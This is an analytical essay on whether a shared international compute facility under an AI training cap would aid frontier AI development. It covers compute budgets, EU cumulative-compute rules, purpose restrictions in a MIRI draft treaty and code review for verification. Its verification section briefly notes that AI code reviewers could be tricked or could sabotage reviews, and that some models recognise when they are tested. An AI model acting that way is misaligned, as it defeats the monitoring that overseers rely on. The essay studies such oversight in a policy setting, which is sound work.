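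The agent did all the engineering without help, but the authors gave its papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and clearly rejected both. It dropped its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. It drew conclusions from small, hand-picked datasets, and when AI reviewers criticised the design, it added caveats instead of changing the experiment. It left more than half of its $3,000 unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways. Two projects are a tiny sample. The authors also knew that an AI had written the papers, but the papers were poor enough that bias probably didn't decide the outcome.

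Agents seem to be far more useful when they work with skilled staff. METR, which measures what AI models can do, studied Anthropic for eleven weeks. Its main finding, as Lorica (2026) summarises it in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, is that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't check that figure, because *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

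Even this result leaves an important role for compute. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that researchers need chips to test their ideas, so AI has to speed up their work by much more than it speeds up progress. She assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, in which case a threefold increase in the pace of new methods requires nine times the labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a similar formula:

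progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Progress 2.5 times as fast requires 5.3 times the labour if compute stays the same, but only three times the labour if compute doubles. Tadepalli argues that faster researchers gave Anthropic a strong reason to buy more research compute, and that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once this is taken into account. He sees this as an argument for limiting research compute, which a run-size limit doesn't do.

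The same formula implies that agents make the facility's chips more valuable. If agents multiply a group's effective labour by ten, each additional chip contributes 3.5 times as much progress (10^0.55 is about 3.5). The facility could also run the agents, since the run-size limit doesn't restrict this. One attempt with Owen and Bye's budget would take the whole facility 18 minutes, so it could host 29,000 attempts a year. If the chips were H100s at top speed, all the experiments in one attempt would total about 10^22 FLOP, the limit for a single run.

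Even 29,000 poor attempts may produce very little. Trammell warns in an Epoch AI report that even millions of automated researchers could be held back by the difficulty of dividing their work and combining the results. For now, the facility's most productive users would probably be experienced researchers who choose what to test themselves and leave the engineering to agents.

### Who captures the results?

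A frontier developer can learn a method found at the facility from a paper or from an employee who changes jobs, or it can see that something works and recreate it. Recreating a result can be quick. Epoch AI cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first.

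Epoch AI doubts that this helps smaller developers most, even though they have more to learn, because large companies also read the academic literature and copy open models. Large companies also hire from smaller rivals and universities. A junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Public compute that helps a student become a good researcher may therefore benefit a frontier company even if the student never publishes.

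The same paper also saves more compute for developers who have more of it. A 1.1-fold efficiency gain saves 9 × 10^24 FLOP in a run of 10^26 FLOP, but only 9 × 10^20 in a run of 10^22. If both developers adopt the method, the larger one still has 10,000 times as much effective compute, and more than that if the gain grows with scale. Small developers can narrow the gap by training on a stronger model's outputs, but the facility's published methods are available to large developers too.

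Copying has limits as well, because companies behind the frontier apparently have to do most of their own experiments. Denain and Wu reasoned that such companies should be able to skip many experiments and so spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax's share is higher than OpenAI's, as this would predict, but Z.ai's is about the same, and the difference at MiniMax mostly disappears when the Hailuo models are excluded. Testing a borrowed method can still take little compute compared with what the method saves. Moonshot's main test of Muon took 8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of what a 1.1-fold gain saves in a run of 10^26 FLOP.

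A published result is sometimes new to only some of the companies. The leading ones keep many of their techniques private, so researchers at the facility may spend months on a method that OpenAI or Google already uses. Publishing it then helps that company's competitors but doesn't improve its own next model. Neither the researchers nor the operator can tell how often this happens, because they don't know which methods the companies already have.

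### Two users with the same allocation

Suppose two users each get 1% of the facility for a year. That is 876,000 H100-hours, worth $1.75 million at $2 an hour. Both want to do scaling experiments like those in a benchmark task from OpenRSI, a research community that tests AI agents on model development. An agent uses 18,432 H100-hours on that task, working with models of 550 million to 2.5 billion parameters, so each user has enough compute for 47 projects of that size.

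One user is a frontier developer that had already planned to run all 47 on rented chips, and the other is a university group that could have paid for only two. Such groups are probably common, since Lambert (2026) argues in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly moving out of reach for people without large resources.

Now assume that each project has a 1 in 500 chance of finding a method that gives a gain of 1.1 in a run of 10^26 FLOP, and that someone else would have found half of these methods in time. Both numbers are invented, and only the comparison matters.

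| | Developer that moves its experiments | University group |
|---|---|---|
| Projects at the facility | 47 | 47 |
| Projects it would have done anyway | 47 | 2 |
| Additional projects | 0 | 45 |
| Money saved | $1.73 million | $74,000 |
| Expected saving per run of 10^26 FLOP from additional projects | 0 | 4 × 10^23 FLOP |

The developer's projects add nothing to the world's knowledge, so they fail the condition that the facility must make a difference. But the developer now has $1.73 million to spend on something else. At the facility's 40% utilisation, that would buy about 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP, three times what the university group's discoveries are expected to save in one large run. If the cap prevents the developer from spending the money on a large run now, the developer can keep it for later or hire more people.

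With three large runs, the two subsidies are about equal, and with thirty, the university's is ten times larger. Anyone can use the university's published method repeatedly, whereas only the developer benefits from its own savings. An operator that excludes frontier developers to avoid subsidising frontier training prevents the transfer of money, but it may increase the amount of new research if universities take their place.

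Few users would fit either column exactly. A start-up might use the facility for half of the experiments it had already planned and for others it couldn't have afforded. A climate scientist with the same allocation could produce nothing that a language-model developer wants.

### Is the subsidy small or large?

The best reason to expect a small subsidy is that frontier companies already do so much research themselves. If a developer could save 26 FLOP of training with every FLOP of research, as in the most favourable example so far, it would move money from training to research until the return fell. In 2024, OpenAI spent nine times as much on everything else as on final training runs. An additional dollar of experiments was probably worth about as much to it as an additional dollar of final training, so a frontier company might value the facility's yearly research at no more than the $175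 million it costs. The value to the company is probably lower, since other people choose the topics and many of them don't work on AI.

The model by Whitfill and colleagues gives a similar answer. They estimate that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year. If experimental compute grew about 5-fold a year, as compute for the largest training runs did, then λ/β is ln 3.5 ÷ ln 5, or about 0.8. A facility that permanently adds 1% to the world's experimental compute would therefore make algorithms about 0.8% more efficient in the long run. That would save about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in a run of 10^26 FLOP. It would take nearly 160 such runs a year to save as much compute as the facility uses.

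An average can be misleading because a few discoveries account for most of the progress. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and the facility could supply that amount three million times a year. Most of those attempts would fail, but one success as important as the Transformer would be worth more than all the compute the facility ever used. The total also grows with the number and size of later runs. At 10^27 FLOP per run, the 160 runs in the previous calculation fall to 16.

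The calculations that make the subsidy look small also assume that companies keep running their own experiments. That would be true under a cap that limits only the size of each run, since companies could do the same small runs on their own chips. But an agreement might instead close private clusters or put them under strict supervision, as the MIRI draft would for any cluster above 16 H100s. Company research would then shrink, and fewer of the facility's findings would have been made elsewhere anyway. If the facility hosted half of the world's remaining experiments, about half of the progress made under the cap would come from it, and developers who trained large models after the cap ended, or in violation of it, would benefit from that progress.

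## What else could a facility check, and at what cost?

A facility that hosts much of the world's AI research could help frontier training even if every job stays small. Its operator could reduce that help by checking more than run size. The least intrusive option is to limit each project's total compute, which the operator already measures, and the most intrusive is to read users' code and decide what they may publish. More intrusive checks catch more of the work that helps frontier developers, but rely more on the reviewers' judgement.

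### A total budget for each project

The operator could limit how much compute a project uses in a year, however many jobs the project runs. This wouldn't require seeing any code. A budget based on chip time would also cover jobs that a run-size limit misses, such as running a finished model to write training data.

Suppose each project gets 10^23 FLOP a year, enough for ten runs at the facility's limit of 10^22.

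| Work | Total FLOP | Share of one year's budget |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments in the original Transformer paper | 4 × 10^19 | 0.04% |
| Testing 10,000 reinforcement-learning tasks with Kimi K2 | 2.1 × 10^21 | 2% |
| Creating the training examples for DeepSeek-R1 | At most 1.8 × 10^22 | 18% |
| AI agents' search in the NanoGPT speedrun | 2 × 10^22 | 20% |
| Rewriting web pages for a run like Llama 3's | 1.7 × 10^23 | 170% |
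| Meta's scaling-law series for Llama 3 | 2 × 10^23 | 200% |
| Multi-token prediction | 3.9 × 10^23 | 390% |

The budget would slow down large scaling-law series and the mass production of text, but it would barely affect environment building or the algorithm research that uses the least compute. Even a budget a hundred times smaller would have been enough for half of the 36 innovations in Barnett's survey. A project that needs more than one year's budget can continue the next year, so Meta's series would take two years. That delay matters little if the cap lasts for ten.

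Automated trial and error would be restricted most. If an AI agent uses the 3,000 chip-hours that Owen and Bye allowed for one attempt to invent a training method, and the chips run at 40% of top speed, the attempt takes about 4.3 × 10^21 FLOP. A project could run about 23 such attempts a year, while the whole facility could host 29,000.

A budget per project doesn't reduce the facility's total compute, which is enough for 1,260 projects of this size. It also gives users a reason to split their work. A laboratory could register ten projects under ten names, so the operator would also need a limit per institution and a rule for when two start-ups with the same investor count as one institution.

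Budgets can't be very small either, because users could get more compute from their own chips. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year at 40% of top speed, which is twice the budget in this example. A tight budget most hurts groups that can't spend half a million dollars on chips.

The harm to other sciences could be large. A climate group might need 10^24 FLOP for work that no language-model developer wants. The operator could give climate science a larger budget, but then it would have to check that the work is climate science.

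### Counting related work together

A facility could also add up the compute used by all the runs that contribute to one result. The EU's AI Act already does something similar for finished models. A general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its provider has to evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain these duties, and an annex sets out what counts towards the total.

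The general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer trains on synthetic data that isn't public, it has to count the compute used to generate the data, including any data it discarded. In an example from the European Commission, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute for all 100 counts. If a developer starts from an existing model's parameters, the compute used to produce those parameters counts too.

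The list of things a developer may leave out is just as important for the facility:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- tests that don't improve the model, such as evaluations
- training the teacher model in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as reward models
- research that improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as experiments that lead to more efficient training methods.

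The last exclusion covers most scaling-law experiments and algorithm research. This suits the Commission's purpose of estimating how capable one model is, but a facility meant to limit progress in methods would need to count this work. It is also unclear how the wording applies to AI agents, because if an agent runs the experiments and writes the improved training code itself, a human may not have learned anything.

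The rule would make a large difference for synthetic data. Training DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model took a quarter of the facility's limit, but adding the compute that produced its examples could bring the total to twice the limit. If DeepSeek had published the examples, only the training would count, and the job would fall within the limit. A shared facility that requires its users to publish their data would therefore exempt them from much of the rule, while making the data available to every frontier developer.

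Counting the compute behind inherited parameters would be much more restrictive. Training the small Llama 3.1 model behind one of DeepSeek's students had already used about 70 times the compute the facility allows. Under the Commission's method, the facility would have to refuse almost any fine-tuning of a good downloadable model. That would close a gap in the run-size limit, but it would also stop a hospital from adapting such a model to its patient records, and a safety researcher from testing whether a new technique makes it more honest.

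The facility could write its own rule that counts all jobs sharing a research question as one project. Meta's series of about 130 runs would then be a single project at 20 times the limit. The operator could also label each saved model and dataset with the jobs that produced it, and add up the compute of all the jobs behind it. But labels can't track a scaling law, because a researcher can read five fitted numbers from a screen and use them in a new project or at another institution.

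The European rules for counting compute seem to have stayed the same since 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists the changes that the Digital Omnibus amendment made to the AI Act in July 2026, and none concerns cumulative compute. The law firm dates the guidelines to 2026 and the Commission's page dates them to July 2025, but both give the same threshold of 10^23 FLOP for classifying a model as general-purpose.

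The dispute in Europe is about the level of the 10^25 threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among those priorities. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass the threshold and that the Commission hadn't committed to changing it, despite requests from experts and EU governments. A facility with a fixed limit would face the opposite problem, because models trained below the limit would become more capable each year.

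The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the EU's Joint Research Centre, discusses how hard it is to estimate compute for complex designs and to find undeclared runs. The operator of a shared facility can measure every job, so undeclared runs are a problem only outside the facility. The European Commission, by contrast, relies on developers' own estimates and accepts an error of up to 30%.

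### Rules on purpose

Compute totals can't separate a climate model from a new way to train chatbots. The MIRI draft tries to do this in its Article VIII, which restricts research according to what it is likely to achieve. The article covers research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify, and gives four examples:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities or dramatically cut the compute it needs
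- ways to spread training over many unmonitored sites or to evade the compute limits
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international office for research controls would sort restricted research into two classes, controlled and banned. States would have to monitor controlled research and let the office review it, and prevent banned research. The office could move the boundary as the field changes, and researchers could ask it for a ruling.

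The draft exempts work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, as long as it doesn't advance general cognitive abilities. Scher and colleagues think such work should be encouraged. The exemption would probably cover most of what scientists outside AI want to do at the facility.

States may not assist banned research, and the draft's definition of assistance includes hosting, funding and providing chips. A facility that checked only run size could therefore put its member states in breach of the agreement by hosting a project that the office had banned. To avoid this, it would also have to check projects against the research rules.

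How much of the four kinds of work Article VIII would cover depends on how the office interprets a few adjectives. Muon's gain might be a factor of 1.9 or only 1.1, and a gain of 1.1 is hard to call dramatic, though ten independent gains of that size would multiply to 2.6. Scher and colleagues go further than the article in their commentary, calling for a ban on all research that might make AI systems cheaper to train or more capable. Under that reading, almost all algorithm research and many scaling-law experiments would be banned. It is unclear whether either reading covers environments and synthetic data, because both readings concern methods and algorithms, and an office could reasonably treat a set of coding tasks as neither.

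Users also have an incentive to describe their work favourably. A company that builds environments for language models could describe one of them, perhaps accurately, as a project on medical reasoning.

For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the draft has a second control that doesn't depend on stated aims. Inspectors check that each run uses only approved methods, for example from a published list. If a developer uses a new method, that is evidence that somebody has done restricted research. The facility could apply such a list to its smaller runs too.

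A list of approved parts would work very well against new training methods. Nobody could have tested Muon at the facility until the office approved it, and under a strict reading the office never would have. But a scaling-law series built entirely from approved parts would pass, because it changes only model size and the amount of data. Most data generation would pass too. The list would burden scientists who invent their own methods, which people do in every field that uses machine learning. The operator would therefore need exceptions for narrow models and someone to decide which models are narrow.

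### Reviewing plans, code and data

To enforce rules on purpose or method, the operator has to look at the work itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) is the most complete survey of ways to do this and lists 28 mechanisms. Aaron Scher is also the MIRI draft's first author, but in this paper he leaves open what research an agreement should restrict and considers only how states could check compliance.

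| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans, review before publication, monitoring software on work computers |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training methods and training data, monitoring of what models write, lists of approved models |
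| Spread of dangerous knowledge and models | 3 | Better security for algorithms and data, limits on models that can do AI research |

The mechanisms useful to a shared facility are advance registration, review of code and data, monitoring of model outputs, and review before publication. Most mechanisms aimed at secret projects don't apply, because the facility's operator already knows who uses it and which machines it has.

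**Research plans.** Users would describe their experiments before getting any chips. Universities already require this for studies on people, and Scher thinks automated screening could be much faster than their ethics committees. Registration mainly prevents honest mistakes, but it also makes violations harder to excuse, since a user who runs something else has clearly evaded the process. It does little against a project whose importance nobody foresees, and Scher warns that "predicting downstream effects of research is inherently difficult". A full plan for the first test of multi-query attention, in 2019, would have shown a reviewer a small translation experiment with slightly worse results.

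**Code.** An AI model could read the code for every job and report only whether it contains a new training method, so foreign inspectors would see nothing else. Scher counts automated code review among the best options for declared organisations. His main worries are that inspectors can't be sure every job is reviewed, that users could trick the model, and that the model could sabotage the review. The shared facility could solve the first problem by refusing to run any program that hasn't passed review.

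The computing cost is small. Suppose a model like Kimi K2 processes 250,000 tokens for each review, at 2 FLOP for each of its 32.6 billion active parameters:

250,000 × 2 × 32.6 × 10^9 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP

Even the tiny runs in the NanoGPT speedrun search took 2 × 10^18 FLOP on average, more than a hundred times as much. The reviewer's mistakes would be a bigger problem than the chips it needs. A reviewer that wrongly flagged 1% of that search's 10,000 runs would produce 100 false alarms from a single project. If the whole facility did runs of that size, it would do 63 million a year, and the same error rate would produce 630,000 false alarms. People can't examine that many cases, so the operator would have to review whole projects and substantial changes to their code, and accept that it may miss something between reviews.

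**Data.** The operator could inspect training data for signs that a model wrote it. Scher doubts that an agreement could easily define an improvement in data, and suggests cruder rules, such as a maximum share of AI-generated text or a list of models allowed to write it. More research is needed on how to check that a user trained on the data it submitted. The operator could also monitor what models write, but a user can disguise the work. Even honest work can be ambiguous, since a million worked solutions to maths problems could be for a tutoring program or for training a frontier model.

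**Results.** The subsidy depends on results leaving the building, so the operator could check those instead. This should work for synthetic data, which is bulky. DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens would take up roughly 17 gigabytes, and the operator could refuse to let files of that size out. But a method can fit on a page or in someone's memory, so the operator couldn't stop it from leaving. Scher says algorithmic secrets in general are often small and hard to protect.

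All these checks require access to users' work. Operators would prefer to recognise restricted research without that access, by the power a job draws, how it uses memory and who submitted it. Cloud companies detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining in a similar way. Scher thinks these signals could help enforce a simple "no training" rule, but that most realistic definitions of restricted research would be harder to enforce. For example, a series of runs that differ only in model size leaves a recognisable pattern, but a biologist choosing the size of a protein model would leave the same one.

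Testing finished models has limits too. If models become more capable without more compute, somebody has probably found a better method. Scher considers such a rise a reason to investigate, not proof, because nobody can predict well how changes in training affect a model's abilities, and some models now recognise when they are being tested.

### Three projects near the line

Suppose hospital researchers want to analyse CT scans with less compute. They divide a scan of 512 × 512 × 300 points into 76,800 small blocks. Standard attention compares every block with every other, which takes about 5.9 billion comparisons. Their method compares each block with only 1,000 others, which takes 77 times fewer. The draft's exemption seems to cover this work because its purpose is medical, but the same code would save as many comparisons in a text of 76,800 tokens. If quality held up, developers of language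 models would want it.

A reviewer could test the method on a small language model, but a frontier developer would want to see the same experiment, and a good result would be hard to keep secret. A better compromise is probably to let the hospital use the method and restrict general-purpose versions of the code, though anyone who reads the hospital's paper could write their own.

The next project is in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network. A group wants to know why some attention heads ignore most of the text. It finds that a fault early in training causes this, and that correcting it cuts the compute needed for training by 10%. No check at the start would have caught this, because the group was sincere about its plan and did not expect the result. Moonshot's discovery of the exploding attention scores in its test model was similar in that looking at a network's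 internal values led to a better training recipe.

Under the MIRI draft, each state would set up a secure channel for researchers to report such accidental discoveries and for the authorities to contain them. The interpretability group, for example, could publish its explanation of the fault without the correction. But a good explanation may be enough for another engineer to work out the correction.

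The third project is a safety method that trains a model to follow instructions and to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information. This would make the model more useful and let companies sell it for more tasks. A famous precedent is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers to guide training. Safety researchers helped develop it, and it became one of the main techniques for turning language models into popular products.

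| Check | Attention for CT scans | Interpretability study | Safety method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget of 10^23 FLOP | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Cumulative compute, with inherited parameters | Passes if trained from scratch | Passes unless it retrains a large model | Fails on most good models |
| Stated purpose | Passes | Passes | Unclear |
| List of approved methods | Fails | Passes until the group tests its correction | Fails if the method is new |
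| Review before publication | Probably flagged | Probably flagged | Probably flagged |

Safety benchmarks don't solve the problem, because a project can report real progress on many of them by making the model more capable overall. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with a measure of their general capability. Many of the safety scores were closely correlated with general capability and with training compute.

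An operator could ask for a stricter result, namely a higher safety score than one would expect from a model of that capability:

safety gain = measured score − score predicted from general capability

This would help the facility choose between safety projects, and it would remove the reward for relabelling capability research as safety research. It wouldn't identify harmless projects, because a method could raise the safety score by more than predicted and also make the model much more capable. The operator would also get the result only after the experiments, when the researchers already know how the method works. A low correlation across models wouldn't guarantee that a particular technique is harmless either, because the correlation doesn't show what any one technique does.

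### Is it worth restricting research at all?

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea. They still propose such restrictions because AI improves through both compute and algorithms, so limiting compute alone lets algorithmic progress continue. They describe three ways this could defeat the agreement.

Steady algorithmic progress would shrink the clusters that inspectors need to find. If the compute needed fell by a factor of 3 each year, work that takes 16 H100s today would take one after two and a half years. At Patel and Han's rate of 1.57, it would take about six years. Inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong. Progress could also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut compute by a factor of 7.2, which is about two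 years' progress at once, with little warning. Somebody could also find an approach to AI that needs far less compute than today's.

This is a strong argument against relying on compute limits for decades, but a weaker one against a cap of a few years, especially if many gains shrink in small runs. It supports checks at the facility only if the research doesn't move elsewhere. Eight H100s were enough for many of the innovations in Barnett's survey, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. If private research stays legal, a strict facility would mostly lose its AI researchers.

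The checks would matter more if states also banned the research. Scher guesses, with little confidence, that effort on frontier research would then fall to 1–10% of its earlier level. The people who continued in secret would still want bigger machines to test their ideas. Reviewing training code for new methods would keep them from running those tests at the facility. Scher considers this one of the most valuable mechanisms on his list.

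The most familiar objection concerns scientific freedom. The draft's main precedent is a 1946 US law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even in private. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that whether the law is constitutional remains unresolved. In 1979, the US government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing the principle of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The United States also used arms-export rules to hold back private work on cryptography until 1996.

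A shared facility can answer part of this objection. Its operator can decline a project, as the committees of large telescopes do every year, and nobody has a right to a particular machine. That justifies budgets and rules about a project's purpose only if the agreement leaves researchers other places to work. It doesn't justify review before publication, which restricts what people may say. Scientists might accept some limits voluntarily. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. But those biologists had recognized the danger themselves, whereas many AI researchers don't accept MIRI's view of the risk.

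States without large computers have another reason to object. Under the draft, the owners of existing data centres can keep them if they accept monitoring, so the United States and China would still have plenty of chips for permitted work. A small state might have only the shared facility, so it would lose the most if the facility refused a project. Its researchers would also have to show their plans to reviewers who may come from richer competitors. The draft relies on access to AI infrastructure as an incentive to join, but that access is a poor incentive if the facility rejects or delays much of what these states want to do.

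A state far behind the frontier could lose a lot if it can't develop new methods for very large models, even though the cap stops it from training one, because efficient methods also help small models. A country that wants a good model in its own language, within 10^22 FLOP, needs them more than anyone. Short deadlines, a right of appeal and reviewers from the states that use the facility would help, as would applying the same rules to private clusters in the United States and China. Scher and colleagues concede that unequal verification could make their agreement look unfair.

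Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that restrictions also forgo benefits, which is why most proposals treat the limits as temporary. He considers a compute limit that rises once an agreed condition is met. In the MIRI draft, one such condition could be years of success in alignment research (how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend). An operator that rejects safety projects because they might also improve capabilities would therefore delay the end of its own restrictions.

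Safety research may help an agreement survive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival powers that have paused frontier AI. As compute grows, a country that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, so the other has less time to respond. Each side keeps to the agreement only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than that side gains from cooperating. In Gan's example, this condition holds for 18.9 months. If both sides also do verified safety research, it holds for 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but the model gives a reason to prefer cheap checks and to allow safety research.

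The last objection is that governments could abuse the monitoring. Scher lists political repression, suppression of legitimate research, excessive surveillance and leaks of secrets among the risks. The MIRI draft replies that an uncontrolled race to superintelligence would concentrate far more power, and that shared control, narrow powers and transparency can limit abuse. Even someone who accepts the claim about the race has reason to doubt the safeguards, because the two states with the most authority over the agreement would also have the most to learn from other countries' code.

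The danger is smaller at a shared facility than under the draft as a whole, which includes interviews with researchers, tracking of their employment and auditors inside companies. The operator needs to examine computing jobs, but it doesn't need to monitor researchers outside the facility. Software could review the jobs first, pass on only suspected violations, and delete the rest. That software would still have access to a dissident's research project, and a member state could stop the project with a broad enough definition of restricted research.
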